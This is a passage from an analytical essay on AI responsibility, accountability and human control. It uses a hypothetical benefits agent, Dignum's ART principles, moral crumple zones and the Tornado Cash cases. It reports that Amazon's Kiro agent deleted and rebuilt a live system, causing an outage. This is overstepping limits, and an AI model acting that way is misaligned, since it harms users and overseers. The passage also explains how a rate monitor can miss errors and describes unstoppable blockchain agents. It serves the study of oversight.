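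This differs from Leveson's conditions for control, which an official could meet while adjusting the agent to reject honest claims. It also doesn't require constant supervision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car in a lane of its own, with signs it can read, might remain under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, though a system that reprograms itself in ways that no longer reflect anyone's reasons might not.

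Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The legal process concentrated on the driver, who could have braked. But the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's plan to test unfinished features on public roads and the state authorities' wish to attract technology companies. They therefore think that Uber and the state authorities both deserve some blame, at least on the face of it, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

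Tracking gives us no way to decide whose reasons are "relevant" when a minister wants to reduce spending and a claimant needs her rent. The theory is also better at preventing gaps than at filling them. Tracing ensures that there is somebody whom we could fairly blame if she were at fault, but she may not be. The vendor's engineer in the tax records case, for example, might understand the agent thoroughly, take her duties seriously and have made no mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their proposal as a sketch and leave it to future work to establish how well it closes the gaps.

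Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that designers have an ethical duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm those systems cause. Goetze calls the tie between designer and system *moral entanglement*.

We already expect parents to help put things right when their children cause damage, even if the parents did nothing wrong. A mother whose son kicks a ball through a neighbour's window may have been supervising him properly, but she still apologises, pays for the glass and talks to him about it. The neighbour would think less of her if she only pointed out, correctly, that it wasn't her fault. The engineers who built the benefits agent could likewise help find the affected households, explain the error and repair the agent without waiting for anyone to decide who was at fault.

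Moral entanglement gives people a reason to act straight away, and those who don't expect blame may be more willing to admit what they know. But a salaried engineer can't spend the vendor's money or open the office's files, so some of the duty would have to pass to the company. Companies also often announce that they "take full responsibility", which is easy unless they have to act on it.

### Whether an agent can itself be responsible

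We could also try to fill the gap with the agent itself. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. It must interact with its surroundings, act without outside prompting, adapt its behaviour through experience, and be able to do moral good or harm. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail we consider. Someone who can read all of a program's code may see it just following rules, while its users see it adapt.

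One of their comparisons is with search-and-rescue dogs. We can recognise a dog that finds a missing child as the source of something good, although the dog may think it is playing a game. In the same way, we could identify the benefits agent as the source of the wrongly stopped payments, and correct or remove it, without first settling whether it has intentions. That is useful when no person is at fault, because the investigation can still lead to action.

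However, Floridi and Sanders don't hold the agent responsible, and the dog isn't responsible for the rescue either. So even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't narrow the culpability gap.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that talk of autonomous machines confuses two meanings of autonomy. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy was the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, and it was the basis of moral responsibility. Medsker and Virmani find only the engineers' kind in current AI, so treating it as the moral kind is a *category mistake*. The mistake is convenient for companies, because talk of an agent's "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who chose its training, permissions and tasks. They mention Air Canada, which argued before a Canadian tribunal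 that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded a misinformed passenger C$812.

Their best point is that nothing suggests the benefits agent can reflect on a principle and decide to live by it, as we expect of people we blame. They are less convincing when they add that an agent's apparent decisions are always the product of objectives and constraints that people chose. People choose how to train a neural network, but they don't choose everything it learns, which was Matthias's original concern.

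Companies can also avoid scrutiny without treating a machine as a moral agent. Medsker and Virmani report that in December 2025, Amazon's programming agent Kiro tried to fix a defect by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. This explanation identifies a human decision, as Medsker and Virmani recommend, but it draws attention to the engineer and away from the agent's attempt to fix a defect by deleting a live system.

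Much of the disagreement comes from using the one word "responsibility" for Hart's four senses. An agent can plainly be causally responsible for harm. People can also give it a task, which resembles a role, although assigning a task doesn't in itself create a duty. The critics deny that the agent has the capacity that would make blame appropriate.

Porter agrees with them about the systems of 2021 but thinks this could change. She sees nothing incoherent or physically impossible in a future system that learns to act out of genuine regard for others, and she would assign such a system a marginal share of the responsibility. People would still bear the rest. When a caseworker follows an order to stop payments she knows are lawful, we blame both her and the boss who gave the order. Similarly, a manager who releases an update that has failed its tests couldn't escape blame by saying that the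 agent should have known better.

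## Dignum's account: accountability, responsibility and transparency

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, has taken conflicting positions on whether a machine can be responsible. In *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017), she argued that when an algorithm can't explain its decision, we can still identify the machine as the cause and call it "the directly responsible entity". But her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2019) states that responsibility "can never lie with the AI system".

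The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The first uses "responsible" in the causal sense, as Hart's captain did when he held winter storms responsible for the shipwreck. But Dignum did change her position, as her definitions show.

### Three principles and their definitions

Dignum's account has three principles: accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). She published one set of definitions in June 2017 and another that September, in the journal article *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017). *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021), which she co-wrote, gives a third.

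| Principle | June 2017 | September 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | "answerability, blameworthiness and liability" | the need "to explain and justify one's decisions and actions" to users and others who deal with the system | being answerable for a system's actions and possible effects |
| Responsibility | "being in charge, or being the cause behind whether something succeeds or fails" | "the role of people themselves", and the system's capability to answer for decisions and identify errors | acting in advance to prevent incidents and breaches of ethical and legal values |
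| Transparency | "openness of data, processes and results for inspection and monitoring" | the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" how a system decides and learns, and to govern its data | openness about the system and about the choices of the people around it |

Between June and September 2017, Dignum dropped blame and liability from her definition of accountability and made it a matter of explanation. The new definition was easier to build into software, but it left out anyone who could penalise a bad explanation. Methnani and colleagues brought such parties back by listing courts, professional bodies, elected representatives, auditors and the public as enforcers of accountability.

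The definition of responsibility changed more. In June 2017 a machine could be responsible for something simply by causing it. By September people and systems shared responsibility, and in the 2019 book only people and institutions could have it, with accountability and transparency as mechanisms that help them take it. The 2021 paper makes responsibility forward-looking and calls accountability a form of backward-looking responsibility, which leaves no separate place for blame. The vendor's manager who released the update for his bonus and the director who joined a week later could both give an account of it, but only the manager did wrong, and the definitions don't capture that difference.

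The September 2017 version is the most useful for designers because it sets a requirement under each heading. For *accountability*, the benefits agent needs some representation of the values and norms that apply to its work, so that it can use them both to make decisions and to explain them later. For *responsibility*, the office needs a way to link each stopped payment to the data behind it and to the people whose choices contributed, such as whoever approved the current version of the agent. For *transparency*, somebody must be able to inspect and reproduce the decision. For example, an engineer might run the same claim through the old and new versions of the agent and see that only the new one stops the payment.

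### Why the chain contains only people and institutions

Dignum wants a *chain of responsibility* that connects a system's actions to everyone who had a part in them. If a bank's software rejects a mortgage application, the chain might include the developer, the suppliers of the data, the legislator who allowed such software and the employee who accepted its decision. Dignum admits that dividing responsibility among them is not simple.

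Dignum keeps the machine out of the chain of responsibility because an AI system is an artefact that people built for a purpose, and an artefact can't be a responsible actor. People also make the decisions that shape its results. She compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie. The pie also depends on the apples and the baker, and the recipe can't make it alone. She also rejects the European Parliament's suggestion of some form of legal personhood for AI. In many countries, the companies and people on whose behalf a system operates are already legal persons, and she thinks that is enough to deal with the legal issues.

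The first reason nearly assumes its conclusion, since the dispute is about whether some artefacts could become responsible actors. The recipe comparison works well for a model but less well for an agent, which can gather what it needs and carry out the task itself. The legal argument is better because it doesn't depend on what machines are like. As long as the benefits office and the vendor exist and have assets, the households gain nothing from being able to sue the agent.

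That argument does need an office or a vendor. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) suggests that some future machines may no longer have a clearly identifiable institution operating them, and that society might eventually have to hold the machines themselves responsible. The lack of such an institution is a problem for Dignum, because a chain of responsibility has to end with somebody. But it doesn't follow that society would have to hold the machines responsible, since losing that institution doesn't make a machine any better suited to bear responsibility.

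A chain of responsibility can also be too long. In the preface to her book, Dignum concludes that we are all responsible for responsible AI, including educators and users as well as developers and governments. This is fine as encouragement but close to useless as an answer to the 64 households, because a duty that everyone shares gives the vendor's test manager no more reason to act than a schoolteacher has. The chain only helps if everyone in it has a specific task.

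### From a value to a rule in the software

Dignum uses *design for values* to turn her principles into engineering. This method starts by asking what designers and affected people care about and makes the answers explicit. She adds three tasks to the analysis phase of a normal engineering project. The team identifies the values at stake, decides who or what will make the morally difficult decisions, and chooses a method for linking values to technical requirements.

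The link has three levels. In the benefits office, the *value* might be security of income. A *norm* serving that value is that no household loses a payment without a chance to object. A *requirement* serving the norm is that the agent notifies the household and waits two working days before it stops a payment. Each level exists for the sake of the one above and also *counts as* fulfilling it, so waiting two days counts as giving the household a chance to object. A claimant who spent those two days in hospital would dispute that, and she can see what to dispute because the office has written the step down.

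Somebody still has to choose the values and rank them. Dignum cites research by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found that people across cultures hold similar basic values but prioritize them differently. She thinks designers can consult the public, but warns that social acceptance doesn't make a choice morally acceptable. She compares such consultation to an emperor reading the mood of the crowd at the circus.

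The decision about who handles moral choices has four possible answers in the June 2017 paper, and each puts accountability and responsibility somewhere else.

| Who or what decides | A version for the benefits office | Who has accountability and responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A caseworker confirms each stopped payment. | the caseworker |
| The surroundings | The payment system rejects any stop without two days' notice. | institutions |
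| An *artificial moral agent*, which reasons about right and wrong | The agent weighs a household's need against the risk of fraud. | the agent |
| Chance | The agent chooses at random between two equally doubtful claims. | nobody |

The 2019 book abandons the third row. An agent may still reason about values, but people have to answer for the result. The fourth row was doubtful from the start, because an office that decides by lottery is still responsible for choosing a lottery. The second row is the most promising for this office. Dignum's example is a smart highway, where the road controls the vehicles so that moral dilemmas never arise. Such a rule doesn't rely on a tired caseworker's attention or on the agent's judgement.

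All of this is harder when nobody can see how a system reaches its decisions. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), which Dignum co-wrote, proposes checking the system's inputs and outputs rather than its internal workings. Designers translate each value into norms precise enough to check, and a monitor tests the inputs and outputs against them. The paper claims that if the inputs and outputs meet these norms, the system is guaranteed to adhere to the value.

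Suppose the benefits agent normally stops 12 payments an hour, all correctly, and the faulty update adds eight wrong ones. The office has set a monitor to pause the agent if it stops more than 15 payments in any hour. Nobody has to understand the model for this to work. At 20 stops an hour, the sixteenth stop triggers the pause after 48 minutes. By then the agent has wrongly stopped payments to about six households instead of 64.

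Now suppose the update instead replaces eight correct stops with eight wrong ones. The total stays at 12, so the monitor reports nothing. The guarantee covers the value only as the office translated it into a norm, and a limit on the number of stops is a poor translation of "pay the right people". The office could add a second norm, such as one that forbids the agent from stopping a payment based on a record that fails a format check, but each new norm catches only the kinds of errors that somebody anticipated.

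### Handing control back and forth

Guidelines on AI often call for human oversight, but Methnani and colleagues argue that having a person present doesn't provide it. Someone who must approve every decision becomes a bottleneck and may lack the information to disagree. Someone who only supervises may trust the system too much and rarely intervene, or trust it too little and interrupt constantly. If people step back altogether, they lose the skill they need to take over in an emergency.

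They propose *variable autonomy*, in which the division of work between human and machine can change during operation, anywhere from full autonomy to full human control. Designers must decide which aspects of autonomy can change: what the system may do without asking, how many tasks it has, or what information it can reach. They must also decide whether only a person can shift control (a *human-initiative* design) or the system can do so too (a *mixed-initiative* design).

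In the benefits office, a supervisor who sees complaints rise could take away the agent's permission to stop payments but let it continue its other work. The 20 stops an hour would then go to a caseworker, if one is free. An agent ten times as fast would suddenly hand over 200 an hour, which is work for ten people. Methnani and colleagues therefore require that whoever receives control be capable, available and authorised, and they warn designers not to assume that anyone will respond.

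Dignum and her co-authors value programmed handovers mainly because designers must first decide who gives control of what to whom, when and why. Those decisions define roles, which give people duties in advance and make it possible to trace events afterwards. Whoever takes over also needs to understand the situation quickly, so the design has to give that person the right information.

Methnani and colleagues use the Apple Card as their test case, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Customers complained that men were getting far higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. When they appealed, staff told them an algorithm had made the decision and they couldn't challenge it. Apple required applicants to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency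 and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that under variable autonomy, Apple would have had a named person with enough access to explain a decision and to take it over from the system if it was wrong.

This redesign is hypothetical, so we don't know whether it would have worked. Much of the benefit would have come from employing people who understand the bank's lending decisions and from answering appeals promptly, neither of which requires variable autonomy. Variable autonomy adds the last step, in which a person takes over the decision from the system.

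Mixed initiative raises a further difficulty when the system itself can trigger a transfer of control. Methnani and colleagues think this is desirable in some circumstances, for example when the human is unresponsive or under extreme stress. It makes sense if a driver has fainted, but a system that judges when a person is unfit to be in charge has some power over that person, so somebody must be able to overrule its judgement.

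### Agents with roles and norms

Dignum worked on software agents long before language models could run them. Researchers in multi-agent systems spent three decades designing programs that negotiate, make commitments and follow shared rules. In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), she and Frank Dignum, also of Umeå, argue that today's agents need these ideas.

They object to agents based on language models because good behaviour in the past does not guarantee good behaviour in the future. An agent may book sensible flights for one conference, then book a return flight from the next one on the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. They consider a bad action worse than no action. An agent that gets stuck asks its user, who can solve the problem at once, but if it does the wrong thing, other agents may act on the result, and the user may discover the mistake many steps later and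 have to work out what to undo.

Older agents often had a *belief–desire–intention* architecture, which separately records what the agent takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. A benefits agent of this kind might believe that a form is missing, want to pay entitled households, and intend to write to the claimant. If it wrongly stopped a payment, an inspector could look up the false belief. An agent built on a language model usually keeps no such record. But people have to enter all of the older kind's knowledge by hand, so those agents often lacked the knowledge they needed to act. Dignum and Dignum therefore suggest combining the two, with a traditional agent holding the goals and checking the results while a language model handles the practical details of carrying out an action.

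They also want agents to communicate more precisely. Suppose one city's benefits agent is checking whether a claimant has moved in with a partner. It could ask the next city's agent to report what is already on file, or to find out. The second request might send an investigator to someone's home. Older agent languages had different message types for the two requests, but agents that write to each other in ordinary language can confuse them.

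Dignum and Dignum think that programming norms as constraints an agent can't break misses how norms work among people. We learn most about a norm from the cases in which people rightly violate it, as when a man speeds to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth. Such violations are rare and varied, so a model is unlikely to learn them from data. A caseworker knows that she may accept a late form from someone who has just left intensive care. An agent with a hard-coded deadline would refuse it, and so would the monitor in *Governance by Glass-Box*, unless its designers had anticipated hospital stays.

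Two of Dignum's aims are in tension here, because a norm that software can check is easy to explain and enforce, but one that allows for good exceptions is closer to what people value. For the benefits office, a sensible compromise is to let the agent break rules only in the claimant's favour and have it refer every other exception to a caseworker.

Dignum and Dignum support their argument with examples, not experiments, and they recommend reviving the field they have spent their careers in. Some of their description is too sweeping. For example, they write that most current agents keep no lasting memory of past performance, but some agents on blockchains already store their bad experiences. They leave open who should define an agent's norms. They also hope that agents with explicit duties could become "accountable members of human–AI collectives", which seems closer to Dignum's position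 in September 2017 than to the 2019 book. This hope is compatible with the book if "accountable" means only that the agent can supply an account and a person then answers for it.

### Dignum and Dobbe in the benefits office

Dignum and Dobbe both treat AI as part of a sociotechnical system, want affected people to take part in design, and care more about learning from failures than about assigning blame. But Dobbe starts from a loss that must not happen and looks for the constraints and feedback that would prevent it, while Dignum starts from a decision and asks which values shaped it and who takes responsibility for it.

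In the case of the faulty update, Dobbe would therefore locate the failure in the interaction between organisations, which let the update bypass the office, while Dignum would locate it in choices that nobody made explicit or took responsibility for. Nobody had written down that correct payment matters more than speed, or had the job of explaining the new version to claimants.

An office following Dobbe would therefore test updates on old claims, limit errors by contract and delay each stop. One following Dignum would trace every requirement back to a value, assign a person to each link of the chain, keep records that let an inspector reproduce a decision, and arrange in advance who takes over from the agent.

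An office with money for only one of these programmes should probably choose Dobbe's. Testing the update on old claims might have kept it from being deployed, while a well-documented chain of responsibility helps mostly after households have lost their payments. Once something has gone wrong, Dignum's approach is more useful than a diagram of feedback loops, because a claimant who asks why her payment stopped needs a person who can tell her the reason.

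### Whether the scheme needs a fourth term

Governability is not one of the three principles, but there is some evidence that it is implicit in them. Dignum's June 2017 definition of responsibility includes "being in charge". Methnani and colleagues argue that accountability, responsibility and transparency are all necessary for meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes a similar case for transparency, on the grounds that people can't control a system they can't see into.

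None of Dignum's three principles supplies a *means of acting*, which is one of Leveson's four conditions for control. They do address the other conditions: making values explicit supplies a *goal*, and transparency supplies *observation* and helps people form a *model* of the system. Suppose the benefits agent explains every decision, the office has published the name of everyone in the chain of responsibility, and the head of the office can read the agent's logs as it writes them. If the only person with permission to pause the agent is away until Monday, the head of the office can watch it stop payments all weekend but can't pause it.

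Dignum could reply that people who take responsibility seriously would have made sure somebody was on call. That is true, but people fail in their duties, so a duty to provide a switch does not guarantee that there is one.

Dignum's early papers assume that AI systems are governable but don't provide for it. Both 2017 papers state that AI systems, being artefacts, are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". Both then undermine this assumption by adding that learning systems may act in ways that people can't always direct or predict. A 2018 post, Delft Design for Values' *The ART of AI Design*, comes closer to stating that accountability, responsibility and transparency depend on governability. It calls for wide participation and a more ambitious form of governance, and concludes that the three principles are possible only then.

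So the scheme needs the fourth term. Variable autonomy supplies much of it, because it specifies who can take control of what. However, variable autonomy is an optional feature, and designers could satisfy the September 2017 definitions without it.

### Principles that bind nobody

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) reports that more than 20 companies had published frameworks or principles for responsible AI by 2019, and finds that such principles are often vague and hard to apply in everyday work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 sets of guidelines, found no principle that appeared in all of them. Responsibility appeared in 60, but the survey counted accountability, liability and integrity under the same heading. It also found wide differences in what people meant by each principle.

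Dignum's principles are open to the same criticism. Yorke-Smith (2020), reviewing her book, says its central point is that people should design and use AI responsibly, and asks who would disagree. He regrets that the book has no case studies, but accepts that readers can hardly expect practical detail from a book about principles. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) interprets Dignum's concept of accountability as something outsiders demand and her concept of responsibility as something that comes from within. If that is right, the vendor's responsibility depends on its own conscience.

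In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) observes that organisations agree on the need for principles but interpret and apply them very differently. Her book, as Yorke-Smith quotes it, says that lists of principles aren't enough and proposes acting on them through regulation, certification and codes of conduct.

Codes of conduct, certification and regulation differ in how firmly they would bind the vendor. A code of conduct binds the vendor's engineers only if a professional body can discipline them. Certification binds the vendor if its customers refuse to buy uncertified agents, which the benefits office could do through its contract. Only regulation works on a vendor whose customers don't care about certification, and its force comes from a legislature. The legislature can still use the principles to decide what to require, such as records that let an inspector reproduce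 a decision.

In the abstract of her keynote at the 2025 conference on multi-agent systems, *Responsible AI and Autonomous Agents* (2025), Dignum presents regulation as enabling innovation by building public trust and helping companies stand out from their competitors. That may well be true of a vendor that already tests its updates carefully and wants credit for it. But the office needs the law mainly for vendors that save money by skipping the tests, and they have an interest in avoiding regulation.

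## How the three properties come apart

A vendor that skips testing its agent may be able to stop the agent, may have to answer for it and may deserve blame for the harm it does. None of these follows from the other two. Each may be true or false in a given incident, which makes eight possible combinations, and we can find or imagine a case for every one.

In the table below, a person or organisation can *stop* a system if they can end or correct it soon enough to matter. They *answer* for it if they face a forum and possible consequences. *Blame* requires wrongdoing, a causal contribution, knowledge and control. Tornado Cash, one of the cases, is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that people use to hide where their cryptocurrency came from.

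| Can someone stop it? | Must someone answer? | Does someone deserve blame? | Case | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A manager at the benefits office's vendor releases an update that failed its tests. The contractor can roll it back, and a parliamentary inquiry summons the vendor. | Very little |
| Yes | Yes | No | The benefits agent misreads a rare combination of tax records that every reasonable test missed. The head of the office must explain this to the appeals panel. | Using the agent at all may have been too risky. |
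| Yes | No | Yes | A firm knowingly sells false risk scores on foreign tenants, and no court or regulator will hear their complaints. | Journalists can question the firm, and Bovens counts them as a forum. |
| Yes | No | No | A careful volunteer runs a free benefits calculator that gives the wrong amount in one rare case. | Users may think he owes them an explanation. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Courts convict two developers of Tornado Cash, whose programs nobody can change. | People dispute both the blame and whether the service was unstoppable. |
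| No | Yes | No | A charity puts a relief fund on a blockchain after two independent audits. A flaw that nobody spotted pays the wrong families, and the director must explain this to a regulator. | Releasing a program that nobody can correct may be careless in itself. |
| No | No | Yes | An anonymous thief releases a program that empties strangers' digital wallets and that nobody can change. | Investigators may identify her later. |
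| No | No | No | An agent that pays for its own servers keeps giving outdated medical advice years after its careful maker died. | A careful maker might have given it an end date. |

The two rows in which nobody can stop the system and nobody deserves blame are the least certain. Whoever releases such a program has chosen to leave out an off switch and needs a good reason for that choice. The charity might have one if it feared that a corrupt government would divert the money.

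Real cases for the last row are especially hard to find. Hu and Rong present Spore.fun as a system with no human principal to address. It is a group of AI agents on a blockchain that pay for their own computing and produce offspring. But Hu and Rong also mention its original deployers, who can't end the agents. A court could presumably question the deployers if it found them, so Spore.fun probably belongs in a higher row.

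The table doesn't show whether one person has all three properties. In the top row, the contractor can stop the agent, the vendor must answer for it and the manager deserves the blame. This division can work well enough, unless people blame whoever was closest when the system failed.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term that Dobbe uses for people who are blamed despite having had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology, because people continue to think of it as faultless.

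One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. But a pipe that helped set off the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

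Air France Flight 447 is a clearer example of how design can put someone in this position. On 1 June 2009, while the plane was over the Atlantic, ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control without the usual automatic protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and the plane starts to fall.

To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but one of the pilots raised it. The controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing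 all 228 people on board.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the system gave them, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks aviation rules encourage this. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and autopilot work together, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

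The pilots made a fatal mistake, but a French appeal court has since blamed Air France and Airbus for the crash. A lower court had acquitted both companies of manslaughter in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the Paris Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2026 and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and Air France had failed to train its pilots. LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* mentions an Associated Press investigation that found Airbus had known about problems with this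 type of sensor since at least 2002.

The court fined each company €225,000, the legal maximum. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal. The words "solely and entirely" may go too far, since the pilots' mistake also contributed to the crash. The case was only against companies, and Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died in the crash, was outraged that no executive had to answer for it.

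Not every operator ends up in a moral crumple zone. The technicians who gave patients overdoses with the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped blame. Elish points out that those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the only sign the technicians had that the machine had malfunctioned.

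The risk is greater right after a widely reported accident. Within days of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled whenever that software was driving.

Elish draws mostly on American press coverage of a few famous accidents, so her work is better evidence of how blame gets misplaced than of how often this happens. In the benefits office, the person most likely to be wrongly blamed is the caseworker with 18 seconds to confirm each decision, because her name is on every stopped payment.

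### A conviction that stopped nothing

The Flight 447 pilots had their hands on the controls, whereas Tornado Cash's developers had given up control of its main programs before prosecutors charged anyone.

Anyone can see which Ethereum address sends money to which. Tornado Cash pools many users' deposits, which breaks the visible link between the address that deposits money and the one that withdraws it. It runs on *smart contracts*, which are programs stored on the blockchain. According to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*, nobody could change these contracts after their launch. Tornado Cash gives law-abiding people privacy, but it also helps criminals launder money.

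In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, stating that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) studied the effects in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Transaction volume fell by about 72%, the number of different addresses using the service also fell sharply, and usage stayed low. But the total value of deposits recovered and rose above its earlier level in every pool except the one for the largest deposits. A bigger pool hides each user better, so although the sanctions drove many people away, the service remained useful to those who stayed.

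The contracts also depend on people who had no part in creating them. A transaction takes effect only once the network adds it to its ledger as part of a batch called a *block*. Specialists called builders assemble most blocks and can leave out Tornado Cash transactions. As a group, they did not, and the share of blocks containing such transactions generally rose after the sanctions. But when a US court ruled in the Treasury's favour in August 2023, some large builders began to exclude them. Two builders then accounted for over half of the blocks that still contained them.

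Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions tended to pay lower fees, so Brownworth and colleagues infer that people who kept processing these transactions did so on principle rather than for money. They also describe Ethereum's resistance to censorship as fragile. Nobody could stop the contracts, but it is less certain that the whole sociotechnical system was unstoppable. If a few more builders had refused these transactions, the service might have become slow and unreliable, though a single willing builder could perhaps have kept it going.

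Prosecutors could still reach the developers. Hu and Rong report that a court sentenced one co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison while the contracts kept running. They call this an *incapacitation gap*, meaning that the law can compel a person without changing the system.

The American case against another co-founder, Roman Storm, remains open. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, a Manhattan jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the two open charges up to 20 years each. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence. CVJ.CH reported in August 2026 that she had not yet ruled and had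 postponed the retrial on the open charges to 26 April 2027. The Treasury has lifted the sanctions, a decision Storm cites in a post reported in CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*.

In the same post, Storm objects that he faces prison for "a protocol I don't control". Prosecutors claim that he kept operating Tornado Cash after the sanctions. Both may be partly right if by "protocol" Storm means the contracts, and by "Tornado Cash" the prosecutors mean the business around them. The jury's only guilty verdict concerns the business, so it doesn't establish that Storm is to blame for everything criminals did with the contracts.

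Storm's lawyers cite a unanimous Supreme Court decision from March 2026, which held that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knew about it. The provider would be liable only if it had intended the infringement, for example by encouraging it or tailoring its service to it. This distinction is useful for judging blame, whether or not it helps Storm in court. A developer who publishes a privacy tool knowing that some thieves will use it deserves less blame than one who designs it for them.

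### Whether one property requires another

Some people would say that several rows of the table are impossible, because one property requires another.

The most plausible claim of this kind is that responsibility requires control, but the control can come before the harm, as it did with Hart's drunken captain. Suppose the anonymous thief releases her program on Monday, and on Friday it empties a stranger's wallet. By then she can't stop it any more than her victim can, but she is plainly to blame. The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that she must at some point have had control over something that led to the harm.

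Duties depend more on what someone can do now. On Friday the thief can't have a duty to stop a program that nobody can stop, but she can still have a duty to return the money or warn other people. Before Monday she had a duty not to release the program.

Lechterman describes how some philosophers treat accountability as the conditions under which it is fair to hold someone responsible. On this view, accountability requires responsibility, but someone can be responsible without being accountable. Lechterman's example is a person who commits a crime after sustained psychological trauma has blunted their moral faculties. They acted intentionally, but it would be unfair to blame them fully.

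A person can be accountable for a failure without being to blame for it. For example, a director who joined the vendor a week after the faulty update still has to explain it to the appeals panel. If the panel first had to show that she was to blame, it could hardly begin, because forums often find out who was at fault by making people explain themselves.

The Flight 447 case gives this some support. Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that the companies' acquittal in 2023 covered the criminal charges and came with an acknowledgement of civil liability. They could therefore be liable to the families without being guilty of a crime. The case is an imperfect example of faultless accountability because the court had found mistakes.

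Some of this dispute is about words, because the philosophers use "accountable" to mean roughly "open to blame". They are right that a forum shouldn't punish the director for her predecessor's decision. To be accountable for it, she needs some duty to answer, which her job gives her. Accountability in Bovens's sense therefore requires role responsibility in Hart's sense, but not blame.

Finally, some people regard accountability as only control after the fact. In 2007 Busuioc divided control over someone who carries out a delegated task into three kinds. Before the work begins, the delegator sets limits. During the work, she specifies goals but not each action. Afterwards, she checks whether the other party kept to the limits, and this third kind is accountability. The argument for calling it control is that the prospect of being questioned can change conduct, as with the vendor's tests.

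But if the vendor has gone bankrupt, the benefits office has scrapped the agent, and no other office will ever buy one, no future conduct is left to control. A household that fell behind on its rent may still want to know why, and a former manager who has to tell them is giving an account in the full sense. Pertsev's case differs because the system was still running. His sentence may deter other developers, but it gave nobody control over his contracts.

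Accountability often works as a form of control, provided its findings reach someone who can change the system. After Flight 447, the rules for airspeed sensors and the training of pilots changed. If the appeals panel learns why the update failed but can't make the vendor test the next one, the households get an explanation but still face the same risk.

### Questions to ask after an incident

People investigating an incident can save time, and avoid blaming the wrong person, by asking questions in this order:

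1. *Is the harm continuing, and who can stop or limit it?* In the benefits office this is the contractor. It may also be someone outside the organisations that run the system, like Ethereum's builders.
2. *Who holds the records, and could they delete them?* The vendor has the test reports, so somebody should secure copies before arguing about fault.
3. *Which forum can demand an explanation, and from whom?* The appeals panel can question the office. It may take parliament to question the vendor.
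4. *What did each person know and control, both at the time and earlier?* The manager knew about the failed tests. Other people decided how many caseworkers there would be and whether the office could refuse an update.
5. *Did the person in the headlines have the information, time and authority to act differently?* A caseworker with 18 seconds for each decision did not.
6. *Who must repair the harm and prevent the next failure, and can they?* The office must pay the households, but it can't refuse a bad update until someone changes its contract with the vendor.

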